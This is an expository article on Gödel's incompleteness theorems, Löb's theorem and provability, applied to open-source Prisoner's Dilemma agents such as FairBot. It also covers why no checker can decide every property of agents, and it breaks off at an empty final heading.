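# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the limits of formal verification for agents that reason about each other

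## Formal systems, Gödel's two theorems and Löb's theorem

In 1931, Kurt Gödel published two theorems in mathematical logic, now called the incompleteness theorems, about what a fixed set of axioms can and cannot prove. They matter in a branch of game theory whose players are computer programs that read each other's source code before they act. Such a program can base its move on what it can prove about its opponent. If the opponent does the same, the program has to prove statements about proofs, including its own, and Gödel's theorems limit which of those statements it can prove.

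The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

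Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. So two players who don't know how the other works both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The exact numbers don't matter. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

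The case for defecting is less clear when each player has the other's source code, because an opponent that reads a defector's code may defect in return. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the economist Ken Binmore was considering such players in the 1980s. He modelled them as Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange code numbers before the game starts. Logicians and computer scientists now call this a source-code game, or an open-source game.

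To act on certainty about its opponent, a program needs a proof, and every proof is made in some formal system. Can one formal system describe every encounter between such programs and also prove how each one turns out? The difficulty is entirely in proving the outcomes, and understanding its source requires about half a dozen tools from logic.

### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and inference rules, all precise enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a valid proof. The standard formal system for the natural numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), addition, multiplication and the usual logical words. A handful of axioms specify how these operations behave. The remaining axioms express induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number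 has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that the language can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that checking whether a sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task. PA therefore meets the definition of a formal system even though its list of axioms is infinite.

A system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *sound* if it proves only true statements. It is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A sound system is consistent, since contradictions are not true, but some consistent systems prove false statements, as a later example shows. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless.

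Soundness is the property that matters for agents because it guarantees that an opponent behaves as a proof about it states, which consistency alone does not guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues therefore assume that the system their programs use is sound.

### Programs and proofs as numbers

The sentences of PA are only about numbers. To make them cover programs and proofs, Gödel numbered the expressions of the language, much as a computer stores a text file as one long binary number. Each formula φ gets a number, written ⌜φ⌝. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too, and so does the source code of a program. Any numbering works, provided that a machine can convert text to numbers and back.

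Operations on text then become operations on numbers. For every such operation f that a computer can carry out, PA has a formula that holds between x and y exactly when y = f(x), and for each particular input PA proves which y is the right one. The statement "program A, given the code of program B, outputs C" can therefore be translated into arithmetic, so PA can describe every encounter between two programs.

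Checking a proof is a computation as well. So there is a formula Prf(y, x) that holds when y is the number of a valid PA proof of the formula with number x, and for any two particular numbers PA proves either that the formula holds of them or that it does not. From it one builds the sentence

□φ, short for: there is a y such that Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝).

In words, some number encodes a PA proof of φ.

Most confusion about the theorems below starts with mistaking □φ for the claim that PA proves φ. Levine (2026) distinguishes the two in *Math for AI Safety*. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that some finite PA proof ends in φ. The sentence □φ belongs to PA's own language. It can occur as a line or a premise in a PA proof, and PA may prove it, refute it or do neither, like any other sentence about numbers. Despite the notation, □φ contains only the Gödel number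 of φ, not φ itself. The sentence □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ, but whether it is true is a separate question from whether PA proves it.

### The three derivability conditions

What PA can prove about its own proofs comes down, for present purposes, to three facts. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version of them in 1939, and Martin Löb the tidy one in 1955. For all sentences φ and ψ:

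- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

(Some authors swap the labels D2 and D3.)

D1 holds because any proof of φ is encoded by a specific number n. PA can prove by calculation that n encodes a proof of φ, and hence that some number does. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ, and PA is strong enough to prove that this always works. Proving D3 requires carrying out the whole argument for D1 inside PA, which is laborious. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, describes the work as "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and omits the details.

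D1 applies only when φ has a proof. It does not give the much stronger implication φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then φ is provable". The three conditions also do not uniquely define provability. An exercise in the same chapter is to show that the formula "x is the number of a sentence" meets all three, though it has nothing to do with proof.

### Self-reference in sentences and in programs

The next tool is the diagonal lemma. For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that

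PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

Informally, for any property F of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence ψ equivalent to the claim that ψ has F. To construct ψ, let e be the function that takes the number of a formula θ(x) and returns the number of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence obtained by replacing x with the formula's own number. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By the definition of β, ψ is equivalent to F(e(⌜β⌝)). But e(⌜β⌝) is the number of ψ, since ψ is β(⌜β⌝), so PA proves that ψ is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝).

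The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking the self-reference too literally. The lemma shows that ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) are provably equivalent, so they are true or false together, but not that they are the same sentence or have the same meaning. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, is the counterpart of the diagonal lemma for programs. For every program M with two inputs, there is a program z which, on input x, does whatever M does on the pair (code of z, x). Moschovakis (2010) notes in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that the statement and its full proof take up the last two lines of a section in a short note. The construction is the same as in the diagonal lemma. Write S(p, q) for the program that results from fixing the first input of program p to be q. Let p be the program which, on inputs t and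 x, runs M on S(t, t) and x, and let z = S(p, p). On input x, z runs p on p and x, which runs M on S(p, p) and x. Since S(p, p) is z, this runs M on the code of z and x, as required.

The simplest case is a program that prints its own source code. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, has one in two lines of Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

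The first line stores a template, and the second prints the template with a copy of itself inserted in the gap. Someone writing a game-playing program can use "my own source code" anywhere in it, because the recursion theorem guarantees that some actual program fits the description.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "x is not the number of a provable sentence". The result is a sentence G with

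PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Informally, G means "I am not provable". If PA proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that PA proved ¬G. By the equivalence, it would also prove □G, which states that some number encodes a proof of G. But no number does, as the previous paragraph showed, and PA can prove this for each number separately. Proving □G as well would not strictly be a contradiction, since no single proof can run through all the numbers, but PA would have proved a false existence claim. A sound system never does, so PA proves neither G nor ¬G and is incomplete.

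This second half of the argument assumed a little more than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a more intricate sentence, roughly "if I have a proof, then my negation has one with a smaller number". Rosser's version of the theorem applies to every consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise.

Each assumption is needed. A system that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is complete and consistent, but no computer can recognise its axioms, so nobody could use it to check a proof. A complete system is possible for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. In an inconsistent system every sentence is provable, so the system is complete.

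Very little arithmetic is enough. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, formalized both of Gödel's theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4, which checked every step. Their version of the first theorem starts from a system without induction, whose axioms cover little more than sums, products and inequalities of particular numbers. This version also assumes that the system proves no false existence claims of the kind just described. Their second theorem requires a modest amount of induction. Computer-checked proofs of the first theorem go back to Natarajan Shankar's in 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi's formalization is, to their knowledge, the first to carry out both theorems entirely within arithmetic.

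If PA is consistent, it has no proof of G. G is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists, so G is true. This is why G is called "true but unprovable", but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that no system can prove G. Incompleteness is always relative to a system. Adding G to PA as an axiom gives a new system that proves G in one line. But the new system meets the same three assumptions, so it has its own Gödel sentence, and so does each later extension, as long as a computer can recognise its axioms.

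### Löb's theorem

The diagonal lemma also supplies the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, which informally reads "I am provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether H is provable. Either answer seems coherent, because H is true if it is provable and false if it is not. Löb proved in 1955 that H is provable, as a consequence of a more general result.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

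The proof of Löb's theorem follows Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove any statement. *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates the paradox with an apparent proof that Santa Claus exists. It uses a sentence S that reads "if S is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its if-part, so Santa Claus exists. We have derived "Santa Claus exists" from "S is true", which establishes the conditional, and the conditional is S itself. S is therefore true without the assumption, so Santa Claus exists. The language of arithmetic blocks the paradox because it has no formula for "true". It does have one for "provable", and the hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies just enough of a link between provability and truth to run the argument with φ in place of "Santa Claus exists".

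Suppose, then, that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. PA proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | diagonal lemma, for the formula "if x is provable, then φ" |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | D1, from the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → φ) | D2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | D2 again, inside line 3 |
| 5 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 6 | □S → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
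| 7 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis |
| 8 | □S → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □S | D1, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any φ, and the hypothesis is first used at line 7. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves S. PA therefore also proves that S is provable, which is the antecedent of line 8, and φ follows.

For Henkin's sentence, PA proves □H → H from the definition of H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Löb also showed that PA can prove the theorem about itself: PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes the branch of logic that grew out of this formula, which treats □ as an operator with a few simple rules.

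### The second incompleteness theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language. By elementary logic, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Equivalently, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

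Gödel himself proved the second theorem differently, using the first. The argument that a consistent PA does not prove G is elementary enough to formalize in PA, which gives PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove ¬□G, and hence G. Since a consistent PA does not prove G, it does not prove its own consistency.

The theorem also applies to stronger systems such as ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly everything they do. Adding an axiom that a system is consistent produces a new system with the same limitation. Let PA+0 be PA, and let each system PA+(n+1) add to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Each system in this sequence proves the consistency of all earlier ones but not its own.

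Whether Gödel's second theorem applies to a consistency statement depends on how the statement defines provability. Under Rosser's definition, a proof of φ counts only if no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬φ. For a consistent system, this gives exactly the same provable sentences as the ordinary definition, but PA proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The second theorem does not rule this out because it covers consistency statements whose □ satisfies the derivability conditions, and Rosser's □ does not satisfy them all. Rosser's definition does not let an agent get around the theorem, since the proof that PA is "consistent" in this sense would also work if PA were inconsistent.

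The second theorem also gives the example promised above of a consistent system that is not sound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, so adding □⊥ to PA as a new axiom creates no contradiction. The resulting system proves that PA is inconsistent. It also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof in PA is also a proof in the larger system. Both claims are false, since neither system contains a proof of ⊥. The larger system therefore proves □⊥ without proving ⊥, which shows that a consistent system can prove □φ without proving φ.

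### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Sentences of the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true", are self-trust statements, which logicians call reflection principles. Anyone who takes PA to be sound takes all of them to be true. PA can express every one of them but, if it is consistent, cannot prove them all.

Let φ be the sentence "17 is even", which PA refutes in a few lines. By Löb's theorem, PA does not prove "if PA proves that 17 is even, then 17 is even" unless it also proves that 17 is even. The second incompleteness theorem gives the same result without Löb's theorem. If PA proved this conditional, it could combine it with its refutation of φ to get ¬□φ, "there is no proof in PA that 17 is even". Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, PA would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by the second theorem if PA is consistent.

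The obstacle also applies to some true sentences. Set theory proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, but Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA does not. So PA does not prove the self-trust statement for this theorem either.

If PA does prove φ, then it also proves □φ → φ, because an implication is provable whenever its conclusion is. So PA proves the self-trust statement □φ → φ for exactly the sentences it already proves, where the statement is no use. An actual PA proof of φ still establishes φ in PA, but PA has no general guarantee, in advance of seeing a proof, that if a proof of φ exists then φ is true.

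### Three programs

Three small programs will serve as examples. In the notation of Barasz and colleagues, X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates when it plays against program Y.

```
CooperateBot(X):
    return C

DefectBot(X):
    return D

FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore the opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself, but the recursion theorem guarantees that a program satisfying the definition exists. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, which depends on the result of the other's search. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate.

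As it stands, FairBot is not quite a program. If there is no proof to find, the search through all possible proofs never ends, and the "else" line never gets its turn. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat agents as formulas of PA. An agent is a formula with one free variable, which stands for the opponent's number, and the agent cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false. FairBot is then the formula for which PA proves

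FairBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(FairBot) = C).

The alternative is to keep the program and limit its search. FairBot_k searches only proofs of at most k symbols, its proof budget, and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. It always halts, but it may miss a proof that exists in PA because the proof is longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this version DupocBot(k), from "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

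## What can be proved about a match between two programs

Much of what PA can prove about a match depends on whether the programs halt. FairBot_k always halts, whereas an unlimited search may run forever. If both programs halt, PA proves the result despite being incomplete. Incompleteness can affect statements that some search never succeeds, statements about all possible opponents, and statements that the proof system itself is reliable.

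### Why PA proves the result of every match that ends

Suppose that program A, given the code of program B, halts after 40 steps and outputs C. We can write down A's complete state at the start and after each step, and encode this record as a number, r. In arithmetic, "A(B) = C" becomes the sentence that some number encodes a correct record of A running on B's code and ending in C. We can prove this sentence in PA just by checking that r is such a number.

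A theorem called Σ1-completeness guarantees that PA can always do this. The Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness*, part of a free logic textbook, proves the theorem in five stages for Q, a system that has no induction axioms and is much weaker than PA.

1. Q proves every true sum and product of particular numbers. Writing S for "successor of", the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y) give 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.
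2. Q therefore proves every true equation or inequality between particular numbers and refutes every false one.
3. A bounded quantifier covers only the numbers below a given number, so it abbreviates a finite list. "Every number below 3 has property F" amounts to F(0), F(1) and F(2) together.
4. Sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded are called Δ0. By working through the finite lists, Q proves every true Δ0 sentence and refutes every false one.
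5. A Σ1 sentence puts an unbounded "there is a number such that" in front of a Δ0 formula. If the sentence is true, some particular number n is an example. Q proves that n is an example, by stage 4, and the Σ1 sentence follows.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that every relation a computer can check can be expressed by a Σ1 formula. The sentence "A(B) = C" is therefore Σ1, and PA proves it if it is true. In that case PA also refutes "A(B) = D", because it proves that a program has at most one output on a given input.

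The argument covers programs that search for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for FairBot_k under the name DUPOC(k). The program goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether any is the proof it needs. With 100 different characters and k = 1,000, there are about 10^2000 strings. The record of FairBot_k's failed search against DefectBot is too long for anyone to write down, but it is finite, so PA proves that FairBot_k defects. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a proof that a search fails may itself be longer than k, which matters when agents with limited budgets reason about each other.

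### Sorting statements by logical form

| Form | Quantifiers | Example | What PA can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | all bounded | "A halts against B within 1,000 steps and cooperates" | proves it or refutes it |
| Σ1 | "there is", then Δ0 | "A halts against B and cooperates" | proves it if it is true |
| Π1 | "for every", then Δ0 | "A's search for a proof never succeeds" | refutes it if it is false |
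| Π2 | "for every", "there is", then Δ0 | "A halts against every opponent" | no general guarantee |

A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, and PA can refute the sentence by checking that counterexample. If the sentence is true, checking the numbers one at a time never finishes, so a proof in PA needs a general argument, which may not exist.

Peano arithmetic can prove that some agents are *unexploitable*, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. One example is CliqueBot, which Barasz and colleagues trace to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee. CliqueBot cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own, and these copies cooperate with it in return.

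PA has no such argument for other agents, even though they always halt and never search for a proof. Goodstein sequences provide an example. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein's theorem states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. ZFC proves the theorem but PA does not, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls it probably the simplest natural example of a truth that PA can't prove.

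Suppose an agent reads its opponent's code as a number, computes the Goodstein sequence from that number and cooperates when the sequence reaches 0. This agent cooperates with every opponent. By Σ1-completeness, PA proves this for each opponent separately. But if every number counts as the code of some program, PA can't prove it for all opponents at once, since that would prove Goodstein's theorem.

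### FairBot against DefectBot

No search method could turn the unlimited FairBot into a program. The forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains that anything able to tell whether PA proves a given statement could also tell whether a given program halts. FairBot could be used in the same way. For any program T, let Y be the opponent that runs T and then cooperates. If T halts, PA proves that Y cooperates, by Σ1-completeness. If T doesn't halt, Y never cooperates, and because PA is sound, it doesn't prove that Y cooperates. So FairBot cooperates with Y if and only if T halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every T, whether T halts.

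Unlimited FairBot can therefore exist only as a formula of PA. DefectBot always defects. FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects too, but PA can't prove that FairBot defects. In what follows, δ denotes the sentence "DefectBot(FairBot) = C".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ → ⊥ | DefectBot always defects |
| 2 | □δ → □⊥ | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | ⊥ → δ | a contradiction implies everything |
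| 4 | □⊥ → □δ | D1 and D2, from line 3 |
| 5 | FairBot(DefectBot) = C ↔ □δ | definition of FairBot |
| 6 | FairBot(DefectBot) = C ↔ □⊥ | lines 2, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | FairBot(DefectBot) = D ↔ ¬□⊥ | line 6 |

The right-hand side of line 7 is the sentence that PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, FairBot defects. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because it would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates either, because that is false. The system PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects.

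Three facts are easy to confuse. PA proves that DefectBot does not cooperate, PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA does not prove that it has no such proof. Duclaux and colleagues draw the same distinctions for searches with a budget. The third fact does not carry over to those searches, because if there is no proof of at most k symbols, the system can prove that there is none.

For each k, PA proves that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, but it can't prove the single statement that this holds for every k. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, a few extra lines would turn it into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and for large enough k, FairBot_k would find this proof and cooperate. A proof that FairBot_k defects for every k would therefore also prove that PA is consistent.

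### Can PA prove that FairBot is unexploitable?

Barasz and colleagues argue in one step that FairBot is unexploitable. If FairBot cooperates with Y, then PA proves that Y cooperates, and because PA is sound, Y does cooperate. The argument assumes that whatever PA proves about Y is true, and PA can't prove this in general.

The case of DefectBot shows that PA can't prove the conclusion in some other way. Suppose PA proved that no opponent exploits FairBot. Since PA also proves that DefectBot defects, it would prove that FairBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot. By line 7 above, PA would then prove its own consistency.

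How much more than PA is needed depends on which opponents count. For opponents that are actual programs, PA+1 is enough. If a program Y exploited FairBot, Y would halt and output D, so PA would prove "Y(FairBot) = D" by Σ1-completeness. But FairBot cooperates only if PA proves "Y(FairBot) = C", so PA would be inconsistent. This whole argument can be carried out in PA, and the sentence "no program exploits FairBot" is equivalent, in PA, to PA's consistency.

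A fixed proof budget removes the need for any extra axiom. Critch and colleagues show that DUPOC(k) is never exploited, assuming its proof checker is sound. For any particular k, PA can prove this without the assumption. There are only finitely many proofs of at most k symbols, so FairBot_k cooperates with only finitely many opponents. For each of them, the proof that FairBot_k finds is a PA proof that the opponent cooperates. PA can therefore prove that all of these opponents cooperate, and also that FairBot_k defects against everyone else.

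### The tower PA+n

PA+1 can prove the outcome of FairBot's match against DefectBot, but proving the outcomes of other matches takes systems further up the tower. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, so it is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥. The next axiom, "PA+1 is consistent", is therefore equivalent to ¬□□⊥. The one after that is ¬□□□⊥, and each later axiom has one more □.

Barasz and colleagues define an agent called TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Against FairBot, TrollBot therefore cooperates if and only if PA proves "FairBot(DefectBot) = C". That sentence is equivalent to □⊥, so TrollBot cooperates if and only if □□⊥ is true. FairBot cooperates with TrollBot if and only if PA proves that TrollBot cooperates with it, which is equivalent to □□□⊥. All of these sentences are false, so both agents defect.

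| Fact | Equivalent in PA to | First system to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | ¬□⊥ | PA+1 |
| TrollBot defects against FairBot | ¬□□⊥ | PA+2 |
| FairBot defects against TrollBot | ¬□□□⊥ | PA+3 |

The last two rows describe the same match, but PA+2 proves only TrollBot's move. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA+2 can't prove its own consistency statement, ¬□□□⊥. An algorithm can work out both moves in any match within the class of agents that includes FairBot and TrollBot, so for each such match, some theory in the tower proves them.

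Not every agent belongs to this class. Let PA+ω be the system that combines the axioms of all the PA+n. Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent's formula can be the sentence "PA+ω is consistent", whoever the opponent is. The sentence is true, so this agent always cooperates. But no PA+n proves that it does, because any such proof would also be a proof in PA+ω, which would then prove its own consistency. No PA+n proves that the agent defects either, because these systems are all sound.

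One could add the consistency of PA+ω as another axiom and keep extending the system in the same way. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes this process for set theory, continuing through the infinite ordinals (numbers that extend counting past the finite). The process stops at the Church–Kleene ordinal, where the language can no longer describe the combined system. Each new system can prove the outcomes of some matches but not others.

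A program that tried to play like the PA+ω agent by checking for contradictions would never finish checking, so it would never move. Critch and colleagues call agents with unlimited time and memory physically impossible. For programs that do move, PA is enough to prove the result of each match.

### What it would take to get completeness back

PA is consistent but incomplete, and it can describe every computable interaction, including those between programs that search for proofs about each other. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from Gödel's theorems, as people sometimes do, that no consistent formal system can describe agents that reason about each other.

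Better axioms can't fix this. Suppose a sound and complete system had computable axioms and could describe every program. One could then find out whether a program T halts by going through the system's proofs until one ended in "T halts" or "T never halts". The search would always end because the system is complete, and the answer would be correct because the system is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible. So a sound and complete system must either describe fewer programs or have axioms that no computer can recognise.

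Arithmetic without multiplication, called Presburger arithmetic, is complete, and an algorithm can decide every sentence in it. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that the worst-case time grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence. The system's more serious limitation is the narrow range of agents its language can describe. Every set of numbers the language can define is eventually periodic, meaning that past some point it repeats at regular intervals. The language can describe an agent that cooperates when the opponent's code number is even, or CliqueBot's rule that the opponent's number must equal one particular n. It can't express "y encodes a proof of x" or "y records a run of x", so it can't describe FairBot.

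Büchi arithmetic can express a little more and is still decidable. It adds a function that gives the largest power of a fixed base, say 2, that divides a number. With this function, it can describe any agent that reads the binary digits of its opponent's code in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory. Such an agent could look for a particular string in the code but couldn't run the code. Adding the same function for base 3 as well makes multiplication definable, so the incompleteness theorems apply again.

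Another option is to limit memory. Two programs with m bits of memory each can be in at most 2^(2m) joint states. If a run takes more steps than that, some state has occurred twice and the programs will loop forever. A model checker, software that explores all the states of a finite system, can therefore answer any question about the run, given enough time. But an agent with fixed memory can't read arbitrarily long opponents or search arbitrarily long proofs. Duclaux and colleagues use a related restriction, allowing only a finite set of programs that all halt against each other. With 50 programs there are 2,500 ordered pairs to run, and the claim "no opponent exploits this program" covers at most 50 opponents.

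Even in a finite setting, the agents' rules have to determine their moves. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge applied model checking to strategies that depend on the opponent's output, looking for pairs of moves that satisfy both strategies. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such pairs, or none. If each player copies the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the strategies. If one player copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both.

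The remaining option is to keep the language of PA and take every true sentence as an axiom. The resulting theory, true arithmetic, settles every match that PA can describe, but no agent could check a proof in it. FairBot also could not use truth in place of provability. Such an agent would cooperate if and only if "my opponent cooperates with me" is true. Against a copy of itself, this rule allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Against an opponent that always does the opposite of what the agent does, the rule leads to a contradiction. This is not a paradox, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so the language of PA has no formula for such an agent.

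## Why no checker can judge every agent

Running two programs against each other shows the outcome of only that match. Before relying on an agent, people usually want to know something more general, such as whether any opponent can exploit it. No checker, meaning a program that takes an agent's code as input, can answer such a question correctly for every agent. The proof uses little more than the recursion theorem.

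### An agent that does the opposite

Let V be a checker for a modest question: does this agent cooperate with CooperateBot? V reads the agent's code and always answers "yes" or "no". Since an agent can use its own source code, someone can write this one:

```
Contrary(X):
    if V(Contrary) = "yes":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

If V answers "yes", Contrary defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. If V answers "no", Contrary cooperates with everyone, so V is wrong either way. V can't find the right answer by running Contrary, because Contrary starts by running V, and the two would call each other forever.

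Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Turing's proof about the halting problem is another example. This argument assumes only that V always returns an answer, so it applies however sophisticated V is.

Contrary halts, so anyone can find out what it does by running it, and PA proves the result. Another checker could judge Contrary correctly by running V on it and reversing the answer, but that checker has a contrary agent of its own. So every checker misjudges some agent, though another checker can judge that agent correctly.

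### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from one question to almost every question about what programs do.

**Rice's theorem** applies to any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof from the halting problem. Suppose a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (Otherwise, use the opposite property.) Choose a program Q that has the property. For any program T, build a new program that runs T and then behaves like Q, much like the opponent Y in the argument about FairBot and halting. The new program has the property exactly when T halts,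 so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. It also applies only to a program's input-output behaviour, so a checker can still easily tell whether a program's code has fewer than 100 lines, or whether the program halts on a given input within 1,000 steps.

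When agents read each other's code, whether an agent is exploitable depends on its code as well as its behaviour. Consider an agent called Impostor, which cooperates only with opponents whose code is exactly CliqueBot's. Impostor and CliqueBot give the same output for every input. But CliqueBot defects against Impostor, whose code differs from its own, while Impostor cooperates with CliqueBot. So Impostor is exploitable and CliqueBot is not, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only properties of behaviour.

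No checker can recognise all the unexploitable agents either. For any program T, let A_T be the agent that reads its opponent's code as a number n, runs T for n steps, and cooperates if T has halted by then. If T never halts, A_T always defects, so nobody can exploit it. If T halts after 500 steps, A_T cooperates with every opponent whose number is 500 or more. These opponents include copies of DefectBot padded with useless lines, which exploit A_T. A checker for unexploitability would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to judge agents that always halt.

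### Three wishes

A perfect checker would always answer, never approve a bad agent, and never reject a good one. Any two of these are possible together for the question about CooperateBot, but some combinations are useless. A checker that always answers can avoid rejecting good agents by approving every agent, or avoid approving bad ones by rejecting every agent.

A checker that doesn't have to answer in every case can run the agent against CooperateBot and approve it if it cooperates. This checker makes no mistakes and eventually approves every good agent, but it never answers if the agent runs forever. No checker can eventually approve all the unexploitable agents and no others, even with unlimited time. Such a checker could be used to confirm that a program T never halts whenever that is true. Running T at the same time would reveal if it does halt, so the two together would solve the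 halting problem.

The most useful compromise is to reject some good agents. Let V_k approve an agent only if it finds a PA proof of at most k symbols that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. V_k always answers, and because PA is sound, it never approves a bad agent. Consider the Contrary that uses V_k. If V_k found a proof that this agent cooperates, the agent would defect, and PA would have proved a false statement. So V_k finds no proof and answers "no", and the agent cooperates, which means V_k has rejected a good agent. PA does prove that this agent cooperates, but every such proof is longer than k symbols.

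### No program plays perfectly

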